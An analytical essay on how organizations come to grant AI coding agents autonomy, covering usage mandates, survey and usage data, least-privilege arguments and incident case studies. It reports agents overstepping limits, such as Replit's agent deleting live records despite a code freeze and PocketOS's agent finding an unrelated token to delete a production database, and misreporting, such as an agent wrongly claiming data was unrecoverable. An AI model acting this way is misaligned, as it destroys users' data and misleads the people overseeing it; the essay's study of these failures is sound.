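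Around 40% of employees used the assistant for the first time in the next two months, so the order did overcome inertia. But 12% of active users submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Of all queries, 31% were repeats or had nothing to do with work. Three months later, headquarters lowered the target to 100. Branches made the change at different times, which let the researchers compare them. The lower target cut queries by 30%, and about 90% of that drop came from repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

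Two details favor the view that incentives drive adoption. The company imposed the tool after most employees had ignored it, so staff enthusiasm cannot explain its spread. Headquarters also lowered the target because branches complained that it was too demanding. It did so without first examining what employees were asking the tool, and so without knowing what work the target represented.

However, the assistant only answered questions. An employee who sends it 200 queries has given it no autonomy, and an Amazon developer can meet a weekly target by asking for one function and checking every line. A target might lead a busy developer to tick "don't ask again" to save time on approvals, but neither the leaderboards nor the Chinese study shows anyone doing so. Usage targets are good evidence that managers push adoption, but weak evidence that they push the later step from rung 3 to rung 4.

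Staff cuts can lead to the handover more directly. If the retailer dismissed the developers who review the agent's repairs, it would have to let the agent act without approval or leave the repairs waiting. The agent could gain autonomy without anyone deciding that it had become reliable. In 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime to handle them. The bank apologized and reversed the cuts, which it could do because the employees had not yet left. A company that noticed its mistake a year later would have to hire and train reviewers again.

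It is unclear how many managers face this kind of pressure. IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 58% of 1,295 companies required some employees to use AI tools, but a company that sells an AI product ran the survey. Rogelberg calls Accenture's approach an exception and cites a study of 6,000 executives. About 90% of them reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their companies over the previous three years, so they had little reason yet to plan around agents that worked.

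### Why organizations copy one another

Executives may set such targets because they fear being the last to adopt AI. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article on Chinese employers that require staff to use AI, identifies managers' fear of missing out as a more common motive than efficiency. It describes employees who pass off plans they wrote themselves as AI-generated because their managers would otherwise reject them. The article is journalism and did not measure motives, but researchers who study how management techniques spread are familiar with the behavior it describes.

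The management scholar Eric Abrahamson argued in 1991 that much research on how management techniques spread wrongly assumed that organizations know what they want and how well a technique will deliver it. When organizations are unsure of either, he argued, they imitate others. He called the result a fad when they copy one another, and a fashion when they follow outsiders such as consultants, business schools and the business press. In a 1996 article he added that managers need to appear rational and up to date, and that adopting the current technique meets that need whether or not it works. His standard example is the quality circle, a small group of workers who meet to solve production problems. Many American companies adopted quality circles around 1980, and most of them dropped the practice within the decade.

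Copying competitors can be reasonable. Abrahamson and Lori Rosenkopf showed in 1993 how a bandwagon can form among firms that fear falling behind their competitors. If every online retailer adopts agents and they disappoint, no retailer is worse off than its rivals, but a retailer that holds back is in trouble if agents succeed. A manager who cares mainly about relative position will therefore adopt agents on thin evidence, and each adoption increases the pressure on the remaining firms. This reasoning does not apply to a failure that affects only one firm. If an agent deletes a retailer's order database, that retailer is harmed and its rivals benefit, even if they all use agents too.

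Abrahamson's work explains why organizations adopt a technique, but not how much freedom they then give it. Research on expectations about technology comes closer to that question. Harro van Lente argued in 1993 that a technical promise becomes a requirement once others accept it. People budget and plan on the assumption that the promised thing will exist, so those who made the promise must deliver it.

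At the retailer, the head of engineering has shown eight colleagues an agent that repairs faults in four minutes. Finance includes next year's expected savings in the budget, and the support team stops planning night shifts. If the agent turns out to need a developer's approval for every repair, somebody has to explain why faults go unrepaired at night. It is easier to give the agent autonomy than to withdraw the promise. Korn Ferry's *Use AI on the Job—Or Else* quotes an analyst who attributes AI usage requirements to a similar pressure, "a massive push to prove that AI investments made sense".

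In this account, the demonstration again helps cause the handover, but not through persuasion. Rosental treated demonstrations as promises made to an audience. If van Lente is right, they also commit the presenter, who may then grant autonomy while privately doubting that the agent is ready. Nobody seems to have tested this for software agents. A test would need records of what managers promised before they granted autonomy, and companies rarely publish those.

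### When the automation did not exist

Some sellers have allegedly gone further than choosing a flattering task and lied about whether the automation worked at all. Nate was a shopping app marketed as using AI to complete purchases on other companies' websites. In 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, alleging that he had raised more than $40 million partly through false statements about the app's AI. Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI* reports the prosecutors' claim that call-center workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand and that the true automation rate was "effectively zero". Neither the authorities nor the press appear to have reported a plea, verdict or sentence since, so these remain allegations.

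If the allegations are true, trying the app might have been as misleading as watching a demonstration. An investor who bought shoes through Nate would have received them because a worker had ordered them, so anyone who judged the software by results would have missed its failures.

In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for drive-through orders. The commission found that Presto had claimed the system eliminated human order-taking, when most orders needed a person's help. Faridi (2026), in *Gaming Company Founder Convicted Of Allegedly Defrauding Investors*, reports that a federal jury in California convicted Japheth Dillman, a founder of the cryptocurrency company Block Bits, of wire fraud and conspiracy on August 24, 2026. The scheme took nearly $1 million from investors. Law360's *Founder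 Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that Dillman falsely claimed the company's automatic trading platform was running. That software was not an AI agent, but both cases involved a false claim about what an automated system was doing.

These cases show that the rewards for appearing automated can be large enough to tempt people into fraud. They also show that the law covers little of the problem. In each case, the authorities acted on false statements to investors, who had bought shares or put money into a fund. At the retailer, the agent did find and repair the tax fault, nobody lied, and the managers chose the permissions themselves.

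### What sellers lose when agents fail

People who doubt this view say that sellers have good reasons to prevent premature autonomy. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst warns that failures can do more damage as agents gain access to real systems, and that the consequences for investors may include legal liability and tighter regulation. Customers can also refuse to buy. *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Faegre Drinker, argues that the lack of meaningful performance protections could stall adoption before it starts. It suggests that sellers run the agent themselves and sell the completed service, which would give them a much more direct interest in getting the work right.

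The example above left out reputation. Suppose a serious failure also costs the seller the retailer's business for the next five years, worth $300,000 in profit. The highest risk the seller would accept falls from 60% to 15%, still far above the retailer's 2%. But if ten similar customers also hear of the failure and leave for five years, it costs the seller $3.4 million in all. The seller would then refuse any risk above about 1.8%, making it slightly more cautious than the retailer.

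So a seller's caution depends heavily on whether other customers hear about a failure and blame the agent for it. Many failures never become public. When one does, the seller may be able to blame the customer's settings, much as Amazon attributed an outage involving Kiro to an engineer's overly broad permissions. Cautious defaults protect customers who keep them, but they also make this defence easier when a customer has chosen to switch off approvals.

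Sellers also advise customers to keep people involved. Anthropic's terms make the customer responsible for judging "where human review is appropriate" before using the model's output. This is sensible advice, but it also leaves the customer with the decision and most of the loss if the decision is wrong. A retailer that followed it would have to work out which of the agent's repairs a developer still needs to read. It can't learn this from the seller or the demonstration, but it might from a few months of the agent's repairs to its own shop.

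## The view that autonomy is earned in use and often granted too late

A few months of repairs to its own shop would give the retailer a record that no demonstration can supply. Some people think agents get most of their autonomy from records like this. At first, they say, a developer approves every repair. After finding that nearly all of them are right, the developer stops reading the trivial ones, and later only monitors the agent and steps in when it goes wrong. On this view, the demonstration may have persuaded the retailer to try the agent, but it had little to do with the permissions the agent holds a year later.

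People who hold this view also think organizations tend to take these steps too late. A grant is late if the evidence justified it earlier. If the retailer's developers have approved 600 layout repairs without rejecting any, and still spend their mornings reading the next ones, they may be wasting their time. Nobody files an incident report about wasted time, so late grants are even harder to count than premature ones.

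*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Waymo's gradual expansion of its driverless taxi service is an example from another field. The view discussed here also holds that organizations mostly grant autonomy this way already.

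### How supervision changes with experience

The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from the API through which customers run their own agents. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

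Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when it needs redirecting. On this reading, experienced users still supervise the agent, and requiring them to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anyone safer.

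Interruptions are better at correcting an agent's direction than at preventing damage. Anthropic found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A command that deletes the retailer's orders may finish before anyone can react. Some agents may offer no way to pause or stop them. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to do so for only 20 of the 30 agents in their index.

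Anthropic also looked at how much harm agents could do. It sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, each a single action such as running a command or sending a message. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved, so the true share is probably lower than 73%.

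The 0.8% is a share of calls, and an agent can make many. If irreversible calls were spread at random, an agent that made 100 calls overnight would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of making at least one irreversible call. In practice they must be concentrated in certain agents, because an agent that edits a test copy may never make one, while an agent that writes to customers makes them all day. The low average is therefore reassuring about agents in general, but the retailer can infer little from it about an agent that holds credentials for its order database.

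Some evidence suggests that people who know a task well give agents longer runs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An instruction from an expert in the task set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Novices reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or higher expertise. This fits the idea that people give agents more autonomy where it works. But Claude judged both the expertise and the success from transcripts, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code.

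### Deployment overhang

The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns have grown. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The length of runs rose smoothly, although Anthropic released new models during those months. If it depended only on the model's ability, it should have jumped with each release. Anthropic infers that the existing models could already have worked independently for longer than people let them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang".

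The longest turns lengthened gradually, without abrupt increases after model launches. This is some evidence against the idea that demonstrations drive autonomy, because sellers put on their most prominent demonstrations at launches. If these persuaded users to hand over more work, the longest turns should have jumped after each one. Users learning to trust the agent would explain the gradual growth, but so would more ambitious tasks and steady improvements to the product.

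Anthropic has two other reasons to believe in an overhang. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, even the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes.

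Anthropic warns that these two durations are not directly comparable. METR's figure measures how long a person would need, while Anthropic's measures how long the model ran. A model that did five hours' worth of human work in 42 minutes would produce the same gap even if there were no overhang. It is also unclear what "can handle" means. A model that fails half the time at five-hour tasks may be very useful to a developer who checks the results, but that failure rate is too high for the retailer to let it work unsupervised on the live shop.

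The smooth curve is weaker evidence about organizations than about individual users. It describes only the longest one in a thousand turns, and turn lengths at nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly stable. A long turn also doesn't necessarily involve much authority, because an agent can work for 45 minutes in a test copy. The retailer issued live credentials in a single decision, which a chart of turn lengths would not show.

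Executives' stated views have changed much less smoothly. According to PYMNTS (2026), 98.3% of the chief product officers it surveyed in August 2025 refused to give agents meaningful autonomy, and by November only 63.3% did. Three months of good results might have convinced a third of them, but that would be fast for trust built through use. The figures do not show what changed their minds, which could also have been a persuasive demonstration or pressure from competitors.

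### How tightly organizations limit their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that most agents in live use had limited freedom to act, which would be surprising if demonstrations routinely led to early autonomy. The study drew on interviews with 20 teams that had built agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described systems in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% had agents that took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% had agents that took fewer than five.

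Of the 31 respondents who said how their teams evaluated agents, 74% relied on people to check whether outputs were correct, more than used any other method. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had laid out the agent's sequence of tasks in advance, and many restricted what it could do, for instance by letting it read live systems but not change them. The teams knowingly gave up capability because a controllable agent was more reliable.

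In healthcare, too, customers allow agents less autonomy than sellers promise. People interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) consistently reported that agents which sellers described as capable of autonomous clinical reasoning worked in practice as tightly constrained assistants. Hospitals have more reason than most organizations to be careful, but the finding suggests that a seller's push for autonomy can fail.

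Pan and colleagues' sample probably overstates how cautious teams are. They recruited through their professional networks and events for people who build agents, and companies chose whether to take part. They also aimed to study successful deployments, so a team that gave its agent full autonomy and lost a database would be unlikely to appear. The study ran from April to November 2025, a long time ago for this technology.

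Newer surveys of developers still show considerable caution. *Agents on a leash* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 63% of whom rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, adds that 60% said their agents could not make system changes without approval. The share using agents at work had risen from 31% to 59% over the previous year. Adoption nearly doubled while most users kept control of what the agents did, which does not fit well with the idea that an organization impressed enough to adopt an agent will soon let it act unsupervised.

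Surveys of executives seem less cautious than Stack Overflow's, but their figures on autonomy are close. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* covers a poll of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, published in December 2026. Of those leaders, 41% said agents could make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. In Deloitte's *State of AI*, 40% of surveyed leaders allow AI to act without human approval, at least to some extent. In Stack Overflow's survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run alone, which leaves 37% who do so at least sometimes.

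Organizations that have agents acting autonomously may be pulling back. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on monthly surveys by VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of such organizations let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The drop may partly reflect who answered. If the drop is real, these organizations were reconsidering plans they had come to see as too permissive, which would weaken the case that the usual mistake is granting autonomy too late.

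None of these surveys can show whether the limits are too tight. Pan and colleagues found that reliability was developers' main obstacle, and that several teams used expert reviewers because they had no adequate tests for their agents. A team that cannot yet measure how often its agent fails has a good reason to keep a person in charge. Showing that a team granted autonomy too late would require knowing what it could already have concluded from its records and how much it lost by waiting.

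### What waiting costs

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting in which an automated check reviews each action, lets safe ones proceed and blocks risky ones, so developers no longer have to approve them one by one. Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, developers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). If the setting caused this, a company that makes its developers approve every action could be losing a fifth of the pull requests they might otherwise produce.

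The figure may not reflect the effect of auto mode, because these developers chose to use it. Someone who produces ten pull requests a week has more reason to switch off approvals than someone who produces eight, because they have more of them to sit through. The first developer would have been 25% ahead before either changed the setting. A company could test the effect by switching auto mode on for a random half of its developers.

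Other studies link agents to higher output but don't isolate the effect of autonomy. Plushcap's *The productivity impact of coding agents* summarizes research by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, who found that organizations accepted 39% more proposed code changes, or pull requests, after the coding tool Cursor introduced its agent. This figure measures the benefit of having an agent at all, and the retailer could get much of that benefit on rung 3, with a developer approving every repair.

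Pull requests are also a poor measure of useful work. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) examined 2,019 pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The developers who opened them had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from another account. In June 2026, a US export directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua found that 297 of its users opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the model's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 once it returned. Losing a stronger model barely affected the count, so either the model helped less than its test scores suggested or the count misses much of the help. Many of these developers were working on their own projects, and results may differ at companies that require a second reviewer.

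Supervision takes effort that pull requests don't capture. Wu and colleagues found that 83% of developers thought agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. An organization would save some of that effort by granting autonomy sooner.

Whether the saving justifies the risk depends on the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting the retailer's agent change page layouts without approval would save $1,000 a month in developers' time, and that each bad layout costs $500 in lost orders before somebody reverses it. A six-month pilot beforehand would cost $6,000 in forgone savings, so it would be worth the money only if it prevented more than 12 bad layouts.

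Suppose that letting the agent change the order database freely would save $4,000 a month, and that a serious failure would cost $5 million. The six-month pilot would cost $24,000 in forgone savings, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that failure by more than 24,000/5,000,000, or about half a percentage point. A company that applied one rule to both tasks could easily grant autonomy too late for layouts and too early for the database. For this reason, there may be no single answer to whether organizations generally grant autonomy too early or too late.

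### Whether familiarity is evidence

This view assumes that users extend autonomy because they have seen good results, but they might also do it because approving requests is tedious. Either reason would make automatic approval more common as users gain experience. The data also come largely from companies that earn more when agents do more.

Cursor, for example, reports that 81% of its heaviest users ran subagents, which take on part of an agent's work, compared with 15% of users in the middle band. But Cursor ranked users by how many tokens they consumed, and subagents consume tokens, so the comparison would show a gap even if no users had learned to trust agents more through use.

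The rise from 20% to over 40% that Anthropic reported has a related problem. The data cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the result five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have disliked approvals from the beginning, so the rise may partly reflect who kept using Claude Code. Anthropic also acknowledges that, because manual approval is the default, some of the change may just be people finding the setting they wanted.

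Anthropic's June 2026 data on settings make the habit explanation more plausible. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written at least one standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules permit far more than they seem to. A developer who is tired of approving small Python scripts may write a rule that allows any command starting with "python". A Python script can delete files, send data elsewhere or run other commands, so the rule in effect lets the agent do anything the developer's account can do. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command outright and that another 43% have rules of this kind, which it considers essentially equivalent in practice. The developer may have seen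 only a few dozen harmless scripts before writing a rule that covers every script the agent later writes. At the retailer, one such rule could move the agent from rung 3 to rung 5 without the eight managers hearing of it.

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Almost all of those requests may have deserved approval, but Anthropic suspects that many users click through them by reflex, and in its experiment with 1,053 testers, most people approved a plainly dangerous command. Users were more selective about the agent's proposed plans, which gave them something to read and disagree with, and rejected 39% of them. A developer's long record of approvals is therefore good evidence about the agent only if the developer read the requests.

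Independent research supports part of each explanation. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Familiarity with an agent influenced what people let it do, but so did the risk of the action and whether it fitted the task. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may be approving out of fatigue.

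Wu and colleagues tested more directly whether autonomy depends on the kind of work or on the developer granting it. Developers who matched autonomy to the evidence would give an agent more freedom where its mistakes are easy to catch. They did so to a limited extent, with 53% granting high autonomy for testing and 39% for security and compliance. But average differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. The remaining 70% could partly reflect developers who had good results with an agent on one kind of work and gave it more freedom there.

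Their other results are harder to reconcile with earned trust. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and showed no sign of compensating with other safeguards. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on self-reports, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible. Still, if knowing about problems made developers more careful, the group that knew of one should have had the lower percentage.

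In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode is safer than bypassing checks because it blocks many risky actions, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But a developer who signs up now can let the agent act without individual approvals from the first day, while earlier users had to change a setting first.

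## The view that faulty permissions, not demonstrations, cause the failures

An agent that acts without approvals from its first day does little harm if its credentials allow nothing worse than misplacing a button. Many engineers therefore care less about why an organization trusted an agent than about what the agent can access. They argue that agents delete databases because somebody gave them credentials that allow it, or left such credentials where the agents could find them. A tired employee or a badly written clean-up script could do the same damage with the same access.

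Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, takes this position in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Commenting on an outage that Amazon's coding agent had reportedly caused, Middleton argued that engineers generally should not be able to run commands on live systems, "AI or not".

As a remedy, these engineers propose least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. An agent that repairs the retailer's page layouts has to change the layout files but does not need the order database, so its credentials should not give it access to that database.

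Engineers find restricting permissions more promising than teaching managers to watch demonstrations skeptically, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose the retailer's agent works 300 nights a year, and on one night in 200 it tries something that would destroy the order database. If its credentials allow this, the chance of losing the database at least once in a year is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. If the managers had distrusted the demonstration and found an agent that errs half as often, the chance would still be about 53%. If the agent's credentials don't give it access to the database, the chance is close to zero, no matter which agent the managers buy or why.

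### Replit's shared database

Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", in which people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025. In a post for SaaStr, he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours and found it "pretty, pretty cool", but that making something fit for commercial use was different. He then started on an app for the SaaStr community. Days later he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). By then he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan.

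According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent could change the live data because Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production. Lemkin had not known this, and SaaStr later admitted that its team had never considered that the databases might be the same. The agent's production access came with the product, so nobody at SaaStr had decided to grant it.

Lemkin tried to restrict the agent, but only with instructions. He declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. The agent ran a database command anyway and deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It then reported that the records could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered them with Replit's rollback function. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing an empty database, but its error about the recovery is a reason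 to doubt that explanation.

The loss was smaller than the headlines suggested. Heise online reports that Lemkin described the app as a demo containing real data and put his own loss at about 100 hours of work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune, the changes he announced included automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which customers can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Lemkin kept using such tools. In SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, his team reports five applications in live use, all built without a developer.

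Engineers would have prescribed separating the databases, which would have protected Lemkin's records even if the agent had ignored all eleven warnings. In TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, similarly advised companies not to rely on AI guardrails alone and to apply the controls that professional developers already know.

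Lemkin's grant of autonomy looks premature when judged by what he could have learned with little effort, since asking Replit would probably have revealed the shared database. But he had no particular reason to ask, and Replit's website advertised the product as "the safest place for vibe coding".

### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, went down after an engineer used Kiro, the company's coding agent. Accounts of the cause differ. The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to Engadget's summary, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed, mainly affecting China. The Stack reports that a senior employee told the newspaper that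 engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that this was one of two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. It called the report of a second outage "entirely false".

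The accounts of the December outage conflict less than their tone suggests. An agent may have chosen to delete an environment, and may have been able to because the engineer's role had overly broad permissions. TechTarget points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

Amazon's explanation is also incomplete, because the broad role would explain how the agent could bring down the service but not why nobody stopped it. Amazon's spokesperson said that Kiro by default asks for authorization before any action. Either the engineer approved the action, perhaps without reading the request closely, or somebody had turned the requests off. Turning them off would have given the agent more autonomy, which would undercut Amazon's statement that autonomy was not the issue. Amazon has since required peer review for production access, but The Stack notes that the company did not specify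 who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

Amazon's history supports its claim that other tools can cause such failures. In October 2025, two months before the Kiro outage, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, doing far more damage than anything reported about Kiro. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget.

None of these accounts explains why the engineer trusted Kiro with the job. Amazon was pressing its developers to use AI every week, so the engineer may have needed no further persuasion.

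### PocketOS and the domain token

PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, lost its database on Friday, April 24, 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, places the deletion on Friday afternoon in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page gives the date as April 24. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) implies that it happened on Saturday, because it calls Sunday the day after the incident. Crane described the loss in a post on Saturday, April 25, and Leib reports that the post had more than 6.8 million views within days.

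Crane was using Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. To do so, it searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. A single request to Railway then took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored in the same volume.

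Nobody had given the agent this token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete data. He complains that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that Railway does offer tokens limited to one workspace or project, but that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

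A narrower token might not have saved the database. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's ordinary tokens limit where a program can act but not what it can do there. If Crane's domains belonged to the live service, a token for managing them would have needed access to the live environment, which also held the database. Crane wants tokens that can also be restricted by type of operation, which would have let a program manage the domains without giving it access to the database.

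The deletion took effect at once because the agent used Railway's API, the interface for programs. Customers who delete a volume in Railway's dashboard have 48 hours to cancel the deletion. When another customer lost a volume on April 13, a Railway employee had already explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the API and to the deletion of backups.

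PocketOS got its data back. At first Crane had only a three-month-old backup, and he spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When he published his post, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Railway recovered it by Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane, according to Leib. Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS has all its data. The machine-written entry in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still lists significant data loss and leaves out the recovery.

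Crane had reasons to trust his setup. He was paying for what he calls the best model the industry sells, he had written explicit safety rules for the project, and Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails against destructive commands. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News. These safeguards affected how the agent was likely to behave but did not limit what the token could do. Like the retailer's managers, Crane concluded too much from good signs, but his signs were a reputation and promises rather than a demonstration.

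The case also weakens the claim that any tool could have done the same. A script with Crane's token would have deleted the database only if somebody had written that command into it. The agent searched for a credential that nobody had given it and used it to do something nobody had requested. Abdelwahab similarly argues that people who run a command know why they are running it, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. The token had done no harm while only people and scripts used it, so access that has been safe for years may become dangerous when an organization starts using agents.

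In another case, the user had deliberately let the agent run dangerous commands. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that Alexey Grigorev, founder of the education site DataTalks.Club, let Claude Code run Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. The agent deleted the site's production database, which AWS restored within 24 hours. Grigorev admitted that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and delegated commands he should have kept for himself. But the precautions he took afterward were extra backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, none of which changed the agent.

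### What collections of incidents add

These cases are well known partly because their victims wrote about them or journalists reported them. Researchers have also collected hundreds of incidents from public sources. Many are attacks, in which an outsider tricks or hijacks the agent. Attacks are little evidence that organizations grant autonomy too early, so the accidental failures are more relevant here.

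*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) draws on 17 types of source and, after merging duplicate reports, contains 487 records disclosed between 2022 and September 2026, each backed by a quotation. In 92 of them a system failed without any adversary, and 87 of those failures harmed someone. The registry has a field for the privileges of the agent's tools, but the researchers left it out of their analysis because so few sources gave this information. This is a problem for the permissions view, because the largest of the collections cannot show how often agents had more access than they needed.

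Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) come closer to an answer in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They used AI agents to find 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and to compare each with the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 records as a result. Two other records contradicted their sources. One had a headline that blamed an agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error. After further exclusions, 199 incidents remained. Of these, 72 caused harm outside tests and researchers' demonstrations, and 62 of those 72 involved no attacker.

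| Main cause | Incidents out of 72 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | The agent acted on the wrong system, file, recipient or amount |
| Unchecked authority | 21 | A human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or narrower access |
| Goal overreach | 10 | The agent went beyond its task |
| Instruction disregard | 7 | The agent broke an explicit rule |

The counts cover all 72 incidents, so they include a few attacks. Language models labeled the incidents, and another model assigned the same cause in 55 of the 72.

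Only "unchecked authority", which accounts for 29% of the incidents, is plainly a fault in permissions or approvals. But Wang and colleagues recorded the cause closest to the agent's decision, so they would count an agent that deletes the wrong database under "wrong target" even if it should never have had access to that database. Faulty permissions therefore probably contributed to more than 29% of the incidents. In one incident, a personal assistant lost track of its user's instruction to only suggest deletions, and deleted more than 200 emails. Read-only access to the mailbox would have enforced that instruction even after the assistant lost track of it.

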